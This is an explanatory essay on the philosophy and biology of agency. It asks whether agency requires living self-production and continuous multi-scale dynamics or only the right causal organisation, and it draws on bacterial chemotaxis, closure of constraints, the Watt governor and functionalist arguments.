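# Does Agency Require the Continuous, Multi-Scale Dynamics of Living Things?

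## What does the question mean?

Agency is the capacity of a system to act by itself according to goals or norms. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what a system must be like to have it. For example, we can ask which of three versions of the same bacterium are agents. The first is swimming up a trail of sugar. The second is in a laboratory freezer, intact but with nothing going on inside it. The third is a computer file that records the position and chemical state of every molecule in the cell.

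Most people who grant bacteria any agency would say that the swimming cell is an agent and the file is not. The frozen cell is harder to classify, because all its parts are in place and it will swim again if the thaw goes well, but for now it does nothing. It is even harder to classify a computer that uses the file to simulate the cell's behavior step by step. Some philosophers and biologists hold that nothing in that computer acts, because an agent has to keep rebuilding itself through coupled changes at many scales, from molecules up to the whole body. Others hold that agency depends on how a system's states cause its later states, and that a chip can implement these causal relations as well as a cell can.

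### Three uses of "agency"

The most modest use is minimal agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), looked for what many rival definitions had in common and arrived at "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". This sets three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the line. It must be the active source of what it does. Its activity must also be governed by a norm that it can fail to meet (a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity). Their test cases show why they require all three. A cell undergoing passive osmosis may benefit from it, but the cell does not drive the exchange. A kitten that its mother warms gets what it needs, but the mother does the work. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors serve no goal. None of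 these counts as agency. A bacterium that steers towards food meets all three conditions, and its norm comes from its own survival, an idea that their formal definition makes precise.

Intentional agency requires much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which an agent is something that can act intentionally, which normally means acting for a reason. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will give it. According to the matching standard theory, she can do this if she has the right functional organisation, meaning that her desires, beliefs and intentions would cause her movements in the right way. The philosopher Donald Davidson showed why the way matters by imagining a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his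 grip slips. His desire caused the movement, but letting go was not something he did. So even a purely causal theory has to take account of the causal route between inputs and outputs, as well as the inputs and outputs themselves.

Bacteria presumably fail this test, but it is disputed whether this means that they lack agency or that the test is too narrow. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds. The biologist and philosopher James DiFrisco draws nearly the opposite lesson in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*. He argues that the word "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another and their beliefs and deliberations, and that it is not clear how to apply it to cells. Some of this disagreement is about the word, since the standard theory can describe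 one kind of agency and leave room for a more basic kind.

In its third use, "agent" is a convenient way of describing behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps to predict it. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, gives the example of a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's path, but for the pigeon it helps to assume that the bird does not want to hit the ground. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats such talk as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power.

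This as-if use makes the question of living dynamics too easy. If we can predict both the bacterium and the computer that runs its file by assigning them the same goals, both are agents and the question is settled. The dispute is about minimal and intentional agency, and it arises only for people who think, as the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha does, that being an agent differs from acting as if one were an agent.

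### What agency is not

None of these definitions mentions consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. According to Ball, biologists now rarely make agency depend on conscious intention. Sonia Sultan, a biologist who defends the idea of biological agency, says that such agency expresses neither conscious desire nor intentionality. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that even the capacities behind moral agency, such as responsiveness to moral reasons, do not require consciousness.

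On some views, a state counts as a desire only if it feels like something to have it, so intentional agency requires consciousness. Anyone who holds such a view cannot separate the debate about agency from the debate about consciousness. Everyone else needs to check whether an argument about consciousness also applies to agency. For example, a proof that silicon cannot feel pain would leave open whether silicon can pursue a goal.

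Intelligence, roughly skill at solving problems, is also distinct from agency. A bacterium can count as an agent with very little intelligence. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran told a symposium in May 2026 that current AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency, because language models, though skilled with words, lack the self-maintaining organisation of living things. Other speakers used different criteria. The ethicist Dominic Martin required only some representation of the world, some goals or preferences, and the capacity to act in light of both, and he suspected that the threshold is lower than people assume. Whether a machine counts as an agent can therefore depend on the definition, even before anyone examines how the machine works.

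### Dynamics, structure and organisation

A system's dynamics are how its state changes over time, including how fast and in what order. For example, a pan of milk on a stove warms slowly and then boils over in seconds. An informational structure is a pattern that someone can write down and copy, such as a recipe, which can describe heating but contains no heat. Wiring diagrams and programs are also informational structures, as are the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to input.

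Causal organisation is the way a system's states bring about later states, and it includes what would happen under other inputs. Think of a lift. Perhaps nobody pressed the button for the fourth floor this morning, but if somebody had, the lift would have gone there, and this is as much a part of its organisation as the trips it made. A film of the lift's morning shows the same trips with none of that behind them. (A lookup table, which lists an output for every possible input, is an awkward case in between.)

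A dimmer is continuous because it can take any position between dark and bright, while an ordinary light switch, which is either on or off, is discrete. The distinction applies to time as well as to value, and something can be discrete in one and continuous in the other. A reel of film, for example, advances in separate frames, but the shades within a frame vary smoothly.

Scale is the size or duration at which a change takes place. In a traffic jam, pistons fire many times a second, cars creep forward by metres, and the jam may drift backwards along the road over an hour. We can describe the drift quite well without mentioning pistons. Much of the argument about agency is over whether we can ignore the small scales of a living thing in the same way.

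The last distinction is between simulating a process, which means computing a description of it, and instantiating it, which means having it actually occur. A forecaster's computer simulates a storm without producing any wind or rain. But a phone running a calculator app does add, even though its substrate, the physical material and machinery that realises the organisation, is nothing like that of a mechanical adding machine. A process run on a computer may therefore be simulated or instantiated, and these definitions alone don't settle which is true of the computer that steps through the bacterium's file.

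### Four claims in one thesis

The thesis that agency requires the continuous, multi-scale dynamics of living things is really a bundle of four claims:

1. The process claim: an agent exists only while something is happening in it. A stored pattern is not an agent.
2. The self-production claim: an agent must keep producing the parts and constraints on which its own activity depends.
3. The scale claim: changes at different scales, from molecules to the whole body, must be coupled so tightly that no single scale can be lifted out.
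4. The continuity claim: the changes must be continuous in time or value, not a series of discrete steps.

The process claim is the least contentious. Barandiaran and colleagues call it evident, even trivial, that time is essential to agency, and they describe a frozen snapshot of a system as "nothing but a picture of a dead organization". This rules out the file as an agent, but it less clearly rules out the frozen cell, which is an actual system and not a picture of one.

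Someone can accept the process claim and deny that agency requires self-production. A chess program is running while it plays, and when the machine is off there is only a pattern on a disk. One could say that the program is an agent only during the game, even though it makes neither its chips nor its electricity.

The scale claim does not follow from self-production. A workshop of robots that make one another's spare parts and keep the power running would produce what it depends on. But if every motor were replaced with one of a different make and the same strength, the work would continue as before, so it doesn't depend on the motors' molecular detail. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for cases like this. On their account, the processes that sustain one another may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. They say explicitly that life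 is sufficient but not necessary for agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, which is stricter than what they wrote.

Scales can be tightly coupled without continuous dynamics. On a stock exchange, trades go through one at a time at prices in whole cents. Single trades move the index, and traders react to the index. The coupling could be so tight that no one could model the index without modeling the traders too, and every step would still be discrete.

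A system can also be continuous without having the other features. The float valve in a toilet cistern rises smoothly with the water but produces none of its own parts. So a discovery that nerve cells compute with smoothly varying voltages would bear on the claim about continuity but not on the claim about self-production.

### Required, or only always there so far?

Each claim could also mean either that every agent found so far has the feature or, more strongly, that nothing could be an agent without it. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, until the nineteenth century everything that flew under its own power had muscles, even though muscles aren't necessary for flight.

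All the uncontested agents are living things. They share metabolism, a watery chemistry and a very long ancestry, so no survey of them can show which of these features makes them agents. Showing that requires an argument about what the feature contributes, for example that without self-production a system would have no norm to follow except one somebody else had given it. Several speakers at the 2026 symposium relied on this kind of argument. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre observed that the goals of AI systems come from outside, and Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI, said the same of the purposes of artefacts in general. In reply to such arguments, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned, rightly, it seems, against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose own goals owe a good deal to biology and upbringing.

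### Why the answer matters for moral status

The answer bears on how people ought to treat machines, because some philosophers think that agency alone could give a system a moral claim on others. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue for a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough for moral patienthood, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, even without consciousness. They exclude thermostats and simple game-playing programs. Robust agency starts with intentional agency and extends to the ability to reflect on one's own desires and judge them by reasons. Their simplest argument is that if satisfying a being's desires makes its life go better, even when it doesn't feel the satisfaction, then anything with desires can be made worse off. They acknowledge that some people think satisfied and frustrated desires matter only in conscious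 beings. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) defends a similar view and adds that taking a system's interests into account does not mean never shutting it down. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026) that satisfying a desire benefits only a subject capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience. He points out that a plant can be healthy without having any welfare. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers, who contributed to the 2024 report, also requires a capacity for consciousness, though not for pleasure or pain, and he qualifies even the consciousness requirement. People on either side of this dispute could accept any of the four claims. If the self-production claim is true, a language model on a rented server is not an agent in the sense that the argument needs, however well it plans, so the argument cannot show that it matters morally. Dorsch,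 in *The Collective Risk Structure of AI Welfare*, connects the question about agency to moral status more directly. He traces much of the moral significance of suffering to a kind of vulnerability, and argues that questions of moral status can be addressed without appealing to consciousness.

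## Why might agency need a system that keeps rebuilding itself?

The main argument for the self-production claim begins with norms. If a bacterium swims away from sugar and starves, most people would say that something went wrong for the bacterium, and that this is a fact about the cell that doesn't depend on an observer. But a planet that drifts out of its orbit hasn't failed at anything. The usual explanation for the difference is that the bacterium must keep doing certain things to stay in existence, while the planet doesn't have to do anything.

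### From acting to staying in existence

Barandiaran and colleagues gave this answer its best-known form. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent does something by itself according to norms, so there has to be a system that does it.
2. The system has to mark itself off from its surroundings. If an observer had to draw the line, the observer would already have to be an individual, and a further observer would have to pick out that one, without end. This is the individuality condition.
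3. The system has to change the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings, in a way that the surroundings typically don't. This is interactional asymmetry.
4. The norm has to come from the system's own organisation. The laws of physics contain no norms, and a designer's wishes belong to the designer. This is the normativity condition.
5. Take a network of processes that sustain one another, each of which would run down alone. The facts about which process depends on which give the network a boundary. They also give it a norm, since some changes would end it.
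6. If such a network also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help to keep it going, it is the active party too, and so it is an agent.

Step 3 is harder than it looks. One could say that the active party is whichever one supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and is still going somewhere. One could also ask whether changes in the system tend to come before changes in its surroundings. Now compare a person who falls off a cliff with a person who dives off it. Gravity and the air do nearly everything in both cases, and the difference lies in a split second at the top that a statistical measure would probably miss. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Write S for the state of the agent and E for the state of its environment:

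dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

In the top two equations, the agent and the environment each change depending on both. Q stands for the conditions under which they interact, such as solid ground under the diver's feet. The bottom equation makes the relation asymmetric, because over some interval T the agent's own state changes p, one of those conditions. When the diver pushes off, the ground is no longer underfoot, and the top two equations then describe a fall.

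The full definition puts the pieces together. A system S is an agent, for a particular coupling C with an environment E, if and only if it meets two requirements:

- S is an open autonomous system. Its processes form a network in which each one depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down in isolation. E consists of the outside processes that affect S and that S affects, and S needs certain conditions that depend on E.
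- S modulates C adaptively. It alters the constraints on the coupling, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The clause about running down describes what they call precariousness, and the norm depends on it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, explains why by comparing kinds of stability. A rock or a planetary system is a conservative structure, which stays as it is until something breaks it. A hurricane is a dissipative structure, which lasts only while energy flows through it, and its overall pattern helps hold it together. Barandiaran sees a rudimentary self in such things, though he doesn't want to call a tornado a full agent. Living things go further by regulating what flows through them. The philosopher Hans Jonas described being as an intrinsic goal for an organism, since an organism has to keep doing something to exist.

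Precariousness also explains the remark that a frozen snapshot shows only a dead organisation. A process takes a certain time to run down, and a snapshot has no time in it. And because the definition mentions processes but no particular chemistry, Barandiaran and colleagues can say that life is sufficient for agency without being necessary. (Strictly, they say this of living things whose conditions force them to regulate their interactions.)

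The argument gives good reason to think that a self-sustaining network can have a norm of its own. The self-production claim is stronger, because it implies that nothing else could have one. The obvious alternative is that norms come from natural selection, so that the bacterium ought to find sugar because its ancestors left more descendants when they did. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) gives an awkward example for anyone who derives norms from self-maintenance. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and bleeding guts, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept away from mating lived longer. The mating is disastrous by the standard of staying alive, though probably not by the standard of selection.

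Barandiaran and colleagues have a possible reply. An adaptive change only has to maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system, and these could be habits or patterns of brain activity. But then they need to explain which processes set the norm when an animal's processes conflict. Explaining norms by selection also has a problem. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, it would have no ancestors, but it would still swim towards sugar and starve if it went the wrong way. So the marsupials show fairly clearly that an individual's survival can't be the source of all its norms, and the synthetic cell suggests that selection can't be either.

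### How deep does the rebuilding have to go?

The philosopher Kathryn Nave thinks that defining agents in terms of processes counts too many things as agents. Her example in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) is the control centre outside Reading that balances Britain's electricity grid. It monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and calls on reserves to hold the power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to match supply to demand, it would stop once its backup generators ran out. The regulation and the supply therefore depend on each other, and each would run down without the other. This brings the system close to meeting the 2009 definition of an agent.

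Nave's way out is to look at the building after a blackout. The transistors and copper wires are still there, and when the current returns the centre picks up where it left off. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and they fall apart without the metabolism that they make possible. In the control centre one activity depends on another, which is also true of the water cycle, and nobody now thinks that the weather has aims. In a cell the very existence of the parts depends on the activity. (Deep cold can hold off the decay, which is why the frozen bacterium is such a hard case.)

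She therefore prefers the "closure of constraints" account from Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. A constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying roughly the same. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without getting used up. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes closure as a network of constraints that produce and maintain themselves as a whole. In a cell, the ribosomes build the enzymes. Some of the enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, which keeps the raw materials concentrated enough for the ribosomes to work. Other enzymes help make new ribosomes. Food still comes in and waste still goes out, so the cell is closed only in the sense that its constraints maintain one another.

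A candle flame doesn't qualify as a system that keeps rebuilding itself, because it melts the wax that feeds it but didn't make the wick. The control centre doesn't qualify either, because engineers replace its broken chips.

Nave also argues that organisms change their own rules. She uses "machine" to mean something with fixed parts that move according to fixed laws. Organisms depend on replacing their parts and on changes in what they can do that nobody could have listed in advance. (Robert Rosen and, more recently, Johannes Jaeger go further, concluding from similar premises that no program could compute what organisms do.) The argument about parts seems stronger than the argument about rules. A bacterium that lived for half an hour and never did a new kind of thing would still need to replace its proteins, and it would still look like an agent when it swam towards food.

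If agency needs closure of constraints, a machine could meet that requirement by making and replacing its own constraints, because closure doesn't depend on carbon or water. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own. They argue that organisms synthesise their own chemical components, whereas any agency a machine appears to have comes from the people who built it. That is a reasonable description of present machines.

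### Putting time into the circle

A diagram of a cell's constraints is a circle of arrows that doesn't show how long anything takes. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to add timing in *A Matter of Time*. Every constraint has two timescales, one on which it acts and another on which the system makes or repairs it. An enzyme may speed up a reaction in milliseconds, while the cell needs far longer to build another copy. The enzyme has to act fast enough to be useful and last until its replacement is ready.

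In their model, each process gets a characteristic delay, τ. They then unroll the circle into a series of time slices, in which what happened earlier affects the probabilities of what happens later. A typical term is

p(φ_{t+τ} | A_{t+τ}, C_t)

Here φ is a process that works on some material, A is the material available now, and C is the machinery that the system had already made by the earlier time slice. The circle therefore never has to close in a single instant, because the cell's present machinery makes its future machinery.

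They also try to state mathematically that the timescales must interlock, by requiring at least one difference between pairs of delays to be positive and another negative. But two of their differences are τ_ψ − τ_θ and τ_θ − τ_ψ. One is the negative of the other, so any system meets the requirement whenever those two delays differ, whether or not it is alive. The interesting claim is the verbal one, that replacement has to keep up with decay.

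On this basis they separate four conditions that writers on agency often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and maintains the constraints it needs, while matter and energy pass through it | A flame |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states in which it can go on existing | A device whose target somebody else sets |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of what may happen next | A regulator with fixed sensors and fixed variables |
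| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the range of things it can sense, do or aim at | A system that only tunes settings within a fixed range |

They insist that the table is not an evolutionary ladder, but it does show that they regard self-production as the basis of biological agency, not all of it. When they remove sensing and response from their model, what remains still rebuilds itself, but they no longer count it as an agent.

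This is stricter than the 2009 definition because it adds anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that accounts like the 2009 one equate agency with robust goal-directedness, which they consider too permissive because flames and thermostats can also behave stably. That seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition requires a network of processes that keep one another going, which a thermostat lacks. The real disagreement is over whether an agent must in some sense look ahead. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, traces of the past that bias what the system does next can be enough, without a separate predicting device, and even a bacterium has such traces.

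### The clocks of a swimming bacterium

*Escherichia coli* swims by turning several long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and the cell runs roughly straight. When some motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles to a new, more or less random heading. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli Analysed by Three-Dimensional Tracking* (1972) and found that runs lasted about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

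The cell can't choose a direction, so it steers by changing how long it runs. Receptors on its surface control how much of a small signalling protein, CheY, is in its active form, and active CheY makes the motors more likely to switch to clockwise. When sugar or another attractant binds to the receptors, the amount of active CheY falls and the current run tends to last longer. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly add small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which brings the amount of active CheY back to its earlier level. This adaptation takes seconds to minutes, depending on the size of the change. Until it is complete, the tags are a record of the recent past. In *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1986), Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg found that the cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds or so before it. Barandiaran and colleagues point out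 that the cell can't detect its position in space, only a concentration that rises and falls as it swims.

The motor's parts are also replaced while it runs. Mark Leake and colleagues, in *Stoichiometry and Turnover in Single, Functioning Membrane Protein Complexes* (2006), attached a fluorescent label to a protein in the part of the motor that drives the rotation. Copies of the protein stayed for about half a minute before others from the membrane took their place. This process exchanges existing proteins, and making new ones is slower. A growing cell breaks down most of its proteins slowly and renews its stock mainly by making more as it grows. It can divide about every twenty minutes in a rich broth, but may take hours in poor conditions.

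| What happens | Typical time | Continuous or discrete? |
|---|---|---|
| The cell moves through the water | Throughout | Continuous |
| A motor changes direction | Runs of about a second, tumbles of about a tenth | Close to discrete |
| The receptors adapt | Seconds to minutes | Discrete for each tag, nearly smooth across thousands of receptors |
| The motor exchanges a part | About half a minute | Discrete |
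| The cell makes new protein | Minutes to hours | Discrete for each molecule, nearly smooth for the whole cell |
| The cell divides | Twenty minutes to hours | Discrete in outcome, since one cell becomes two |

The loop does close, because the sugar supplies energy and material for new proteins, including the receptors and motors that take the cell to more sugar. But the steering is less sensitive to the cell's needs than this suggests. Julius Adler reported in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly digest and ignores others that it digests well. The circuit responds to the molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by using the example of a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. For ordinary *E. coli*, selection seems to explain which chemicals the circuit steers the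 cell towards, while self-production explains why the circuit still exists.

Writers in this tradition often say that an organism must "continuously" regenerate itself, but the argument for self-production requires only that parts be replaced in time. A council maintains a road continuously in this sense if crews keep coming back before the surface fails, even if nobody works on it at night. Similarly, if a part of a precarious system lasts a minute, its replacement has to arrive within the minute, but the replacing can happen smoothly or in bursts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's modulation is "not necessarily a continuous occurrence", and López-Díaz and Gershenson work with time slices. Some of the underlying chemistry may well be continuous in the mathematical sense, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

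Fast and slow processes in the bacterium depend on one another, since the motors turn only because the cell built them. But a constraint, by definition, stays roughly the same during the process it channels. To predict the next ten seconds of swimming, one can treat the number of receptors as fixed. Closure of constraints therefore requires the timescales to be partly separable, so it does not support the claim that they are too tightly coupled to separate.

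### The Watt governor

The continuity claim therefore needs another argument, and the best-known candidate uses the example of a steam engine. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked how to keep an engine's flywheel at a steady speed when the load and the steam pressure vary. One way is to repeat a list of instructions: measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. James Watt's eighteenth-century solution used no instructions. The engine turned a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and upwards, and a linkage closed the valve. As it slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened.

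Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms, ω is the engine's speed, n is a gearing constant, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The engine's speed affects the angle at every moment, and the angle affects the speed through the valve. Measuring and calculating are not separate steps. Van Gelder argued that this device neither computes nor represents anything, and that minds might work more like it than like a computer.

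William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve mechanism uses it for that reason. Van Gelder had anticipated a similar argument and objected that the angle tracks the speed neatly only once the system has settled, and that the two influence each other too closely for one simply to stand for the other. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994) that the governor only has to deal with what is touching it, whereas someone planning next year's holiday has to deal with things that are absent or may never exist. Such tasks seem to require some kind of internal representation.

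Even if both of van Gelder's arguments succeed, the continuity claim doesn't follow. His case shows that a continuous device can control something without computing, but not that control requires continuity. Digital engine controllers now do the same job by sampling the speed many times a second. Van Gelder's own test for a dynamical system, in *The Dynamical Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (1998), is whether it is quantitative, which means roughly that the numerical distance between two states systematically affects what happens next. A system that moves in steps can pass this test.

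The governor is also an odd model for an agent, because an engineer chose its target speed and it makes none of its own parts. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an animal differs in kind from a governor, because the animal's movements through a geometrical world determine what it senses next.

### Does biology need the word?

DiFrisco and Gawne think the whole discussion has little to offer biology. Their main target is the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. One problem is that the same behaviour fits too many goals. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but it would be a mistake to call death their goal. Stem cells, unlike people, can't report what they are aiming at.

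They also object to the idea that the organism "as a whole" causes its behaviour, because testing it would require disturbing the whole without disturbing any of the parts. They prefer explanations like the standard one for how *E. coli* changes its diet. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, two regulatory proteins let the cell switch on the genes for digesting lactose. Calling this a choice adds nothing to the explanation.

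Sonia Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misread the proposal. She said that there is "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it, and that it concerns the physical outcomes of natural processes. In 2022 she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh had defined agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. They argued that this concept helps fill gaps that gene-centred biology leaves in explaining inheritance and new traits. The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar complaint in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne criticise too broad a target, though he grants that it would be bold to claim that mechanisms can't explain agency, and that such a claim would need strong evidence.

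These replies answer the charge that agency is mystical better than the charge that the concept is idle. If agency is a physical capacity with an ordinary mechanism, we still need to know what the concept lets a biologist predict that the mechanism doesn't. Bourrat and Barron's modest answer, in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026), is that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with, and can suggest hypotheses about how something functions. Fulda wants more than this. Cheetahs chase gazelles by running and amoebae chase their prey by following chemicals, and he thinks that only the goal explains what the two have in common. He therefore finds closure of constraints incomplete as it stands, because it locates agency in the physical world without showing why biologists need to talk about purposes.

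The part of DiFrisco and Gawne's paper most relevant to the self-production claim is a brief aside, where they accept that the parts of a cell maintain one another but say that theories of this kind of organisation could do without the word "agency". So they dispute only the label, not the facts on which the claim rests. López-Díaz and Gershenson answer the demand for a research programme with a six-step test. An investigator specifies the behaviour and boundary in advance, separates the constraints from the faster processes, maps what maintains what, and disturbs each constraint to see whether it matters. She then removes one to see whether the system restores it from inside, and repeats the exercise with other boundaries and timescales. The test could usefully show that a supposed case of closure is not one. But it tests only for closure, so a critic could accept every result and still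 ask why closure should make something an agent.

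## Why might the right causal organisation be enough?

According to functionalism, a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Thirst, for example, is whatever state results from a lack of water, makes an animal look for a drink and goes away once the animal has had one. If beliefs, desires and intentions work the same way, then anything whose states play those roles can act for reasons, whether the states are in neurons or in chips. So a functionalist about agency holds that a system is an agent if its states cause one another and its behaviour in the right pattern.

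Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls this pattern the system's causal topology. A property is an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Digestion isn't one either, because if someone gradually replaced the parts of a gut with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. But Chalmers thinks that most mental properties are invariants. He treats belief and learning as the easy cases, because their causal roles define them. His best-known argument is about experience, which is a harder case because a pain has a feel as well as a causal role.

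### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a single neuron in someone's brain with a silicon chip. Tiny devices convert the incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones, the chip computes a response, and other devices convert the response into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. Then a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips communicate directly. This continues until no neurons are left. At every stage, the pattern of causes in the head and everything the person is disposed to do stay the same.

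Suppose the all-silicon person has no experiences. Then either experience vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, which would require a very odd law of nature, or it faded along the way. Take someone halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game, who sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red. He still says the uniforms are bright red and, as far as his reasoning goes, still judges that they are. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience never fades. In a second version, someone can switch between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate. If the two circuits gave different experiences, the person's experience of the uniforms could flip between red and blue without the person noticing.

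This is an argument about consciousness, and only part of it carries over to agency. If the man at the game were 40 per cent silicon and left early to beat the traffic, the same belief and desire would make him leave, by the same causal route as before. His leaving would therefore be an action under the standard theory of intentional agency, as it would at any other percentage. But this follows from how the theory defines beliefs and desires, which is by their roles, so the story about fading adds little.

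The replacement argument is weaker against the self-production claim. If a bacterium's enzymes were replaced, one at a time, with durable devices that do the same jobs, Nave could say that the cell's agency fades as its parts stop depending on its activity for their existence. This isn't absurd, because it doesn't require anyone to be wildly mistaken about their own experience halfway through. A functionalist could reply that an enzyme's dependence on the rest of the cell to rebuild it is itself a causal relation, so a faithful replacement would have to be perishable too. That seems right, but accepting it means granting that ordinary chips may lack some of the causal relations that matter.

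The argument also depends on how small the replaced parts are. A device that copied the brain only as two interacting hemispheres would capture almost nothing. Chalmers therefore asks for a level of detail fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser one might be. If glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also matter, chips have to replace them too. His formal definition gives each part a finite number of states, though he says it could be extended to continuous quantities and continuous time. He doubts this is necessary, because noise in the brain would swamp any effect that depended on a quantity's tenth decimal place.

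All this assumes that each part has a local job that something else could do, but it is disputed whether the brain's scales can be separated that neatly. Chalmers replies that if no chip could do a neuron's job, no silicon system could have the same organisation, so his principle would have no counterexamples. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, similarly points out that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that let only neurons, glia and the like realise the organisation that consciousness needs. Causal organisation could then be enough for a mind even though no computer could have one. We can therefore infer less about actual machines from the principle than it may seem.

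### A running system, not a file

Functionalists don't claim that a stored pattern acts. Chalmers distinguishes a program, which is a string of symbols, from its implementation, which has "real physical causation going on inside" as voltages in the circuits affect one another. He also says that two systems share their organisation only when they are in corresponding states. For example, his sleeping twin may have a very similar brain but doesn't share his experiences. The file that records a bacterium's molecules therefore fails the functionalist's test as clearly as it fails Barandiaran's.

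Activity isn't enough either. Chalmers says a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states that he goes through in his whole life without being a cognitive system, because it couldn't have gone through any other sequence.

### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that far too many things would count as having any given causal organisation. His argument uses finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument and then replies to it.

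Putnam argued that a rock implements every automaton that takes no input. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, A and B, while a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call its condition in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we define state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and state *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through *abababa* over the seven minutes, which matches the automaton's ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input, and Putnam had a related argument for automata with inputs. If he was right, a functionalist would have to admit that minds are almost everywhere or give up functionalism.

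Putnam's definitions, much like the film of the lift, only record what happened. Chalmers replies that if a system implements an automaton in which B follows A, then being in state *a* must reliably cause it to go into state *b*, and would have to do so in other circumstances too. The rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a physical state that the definitions don't include. Most automata also have rules that a particular run never uses, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

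Chalmers then shows that Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's readings can stand for the successive states of the actual run, and other settings of the dial can stand for the runs that didn't happen. This makes all the "would have" statements true, so the rock does implement every automaton without inputs. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

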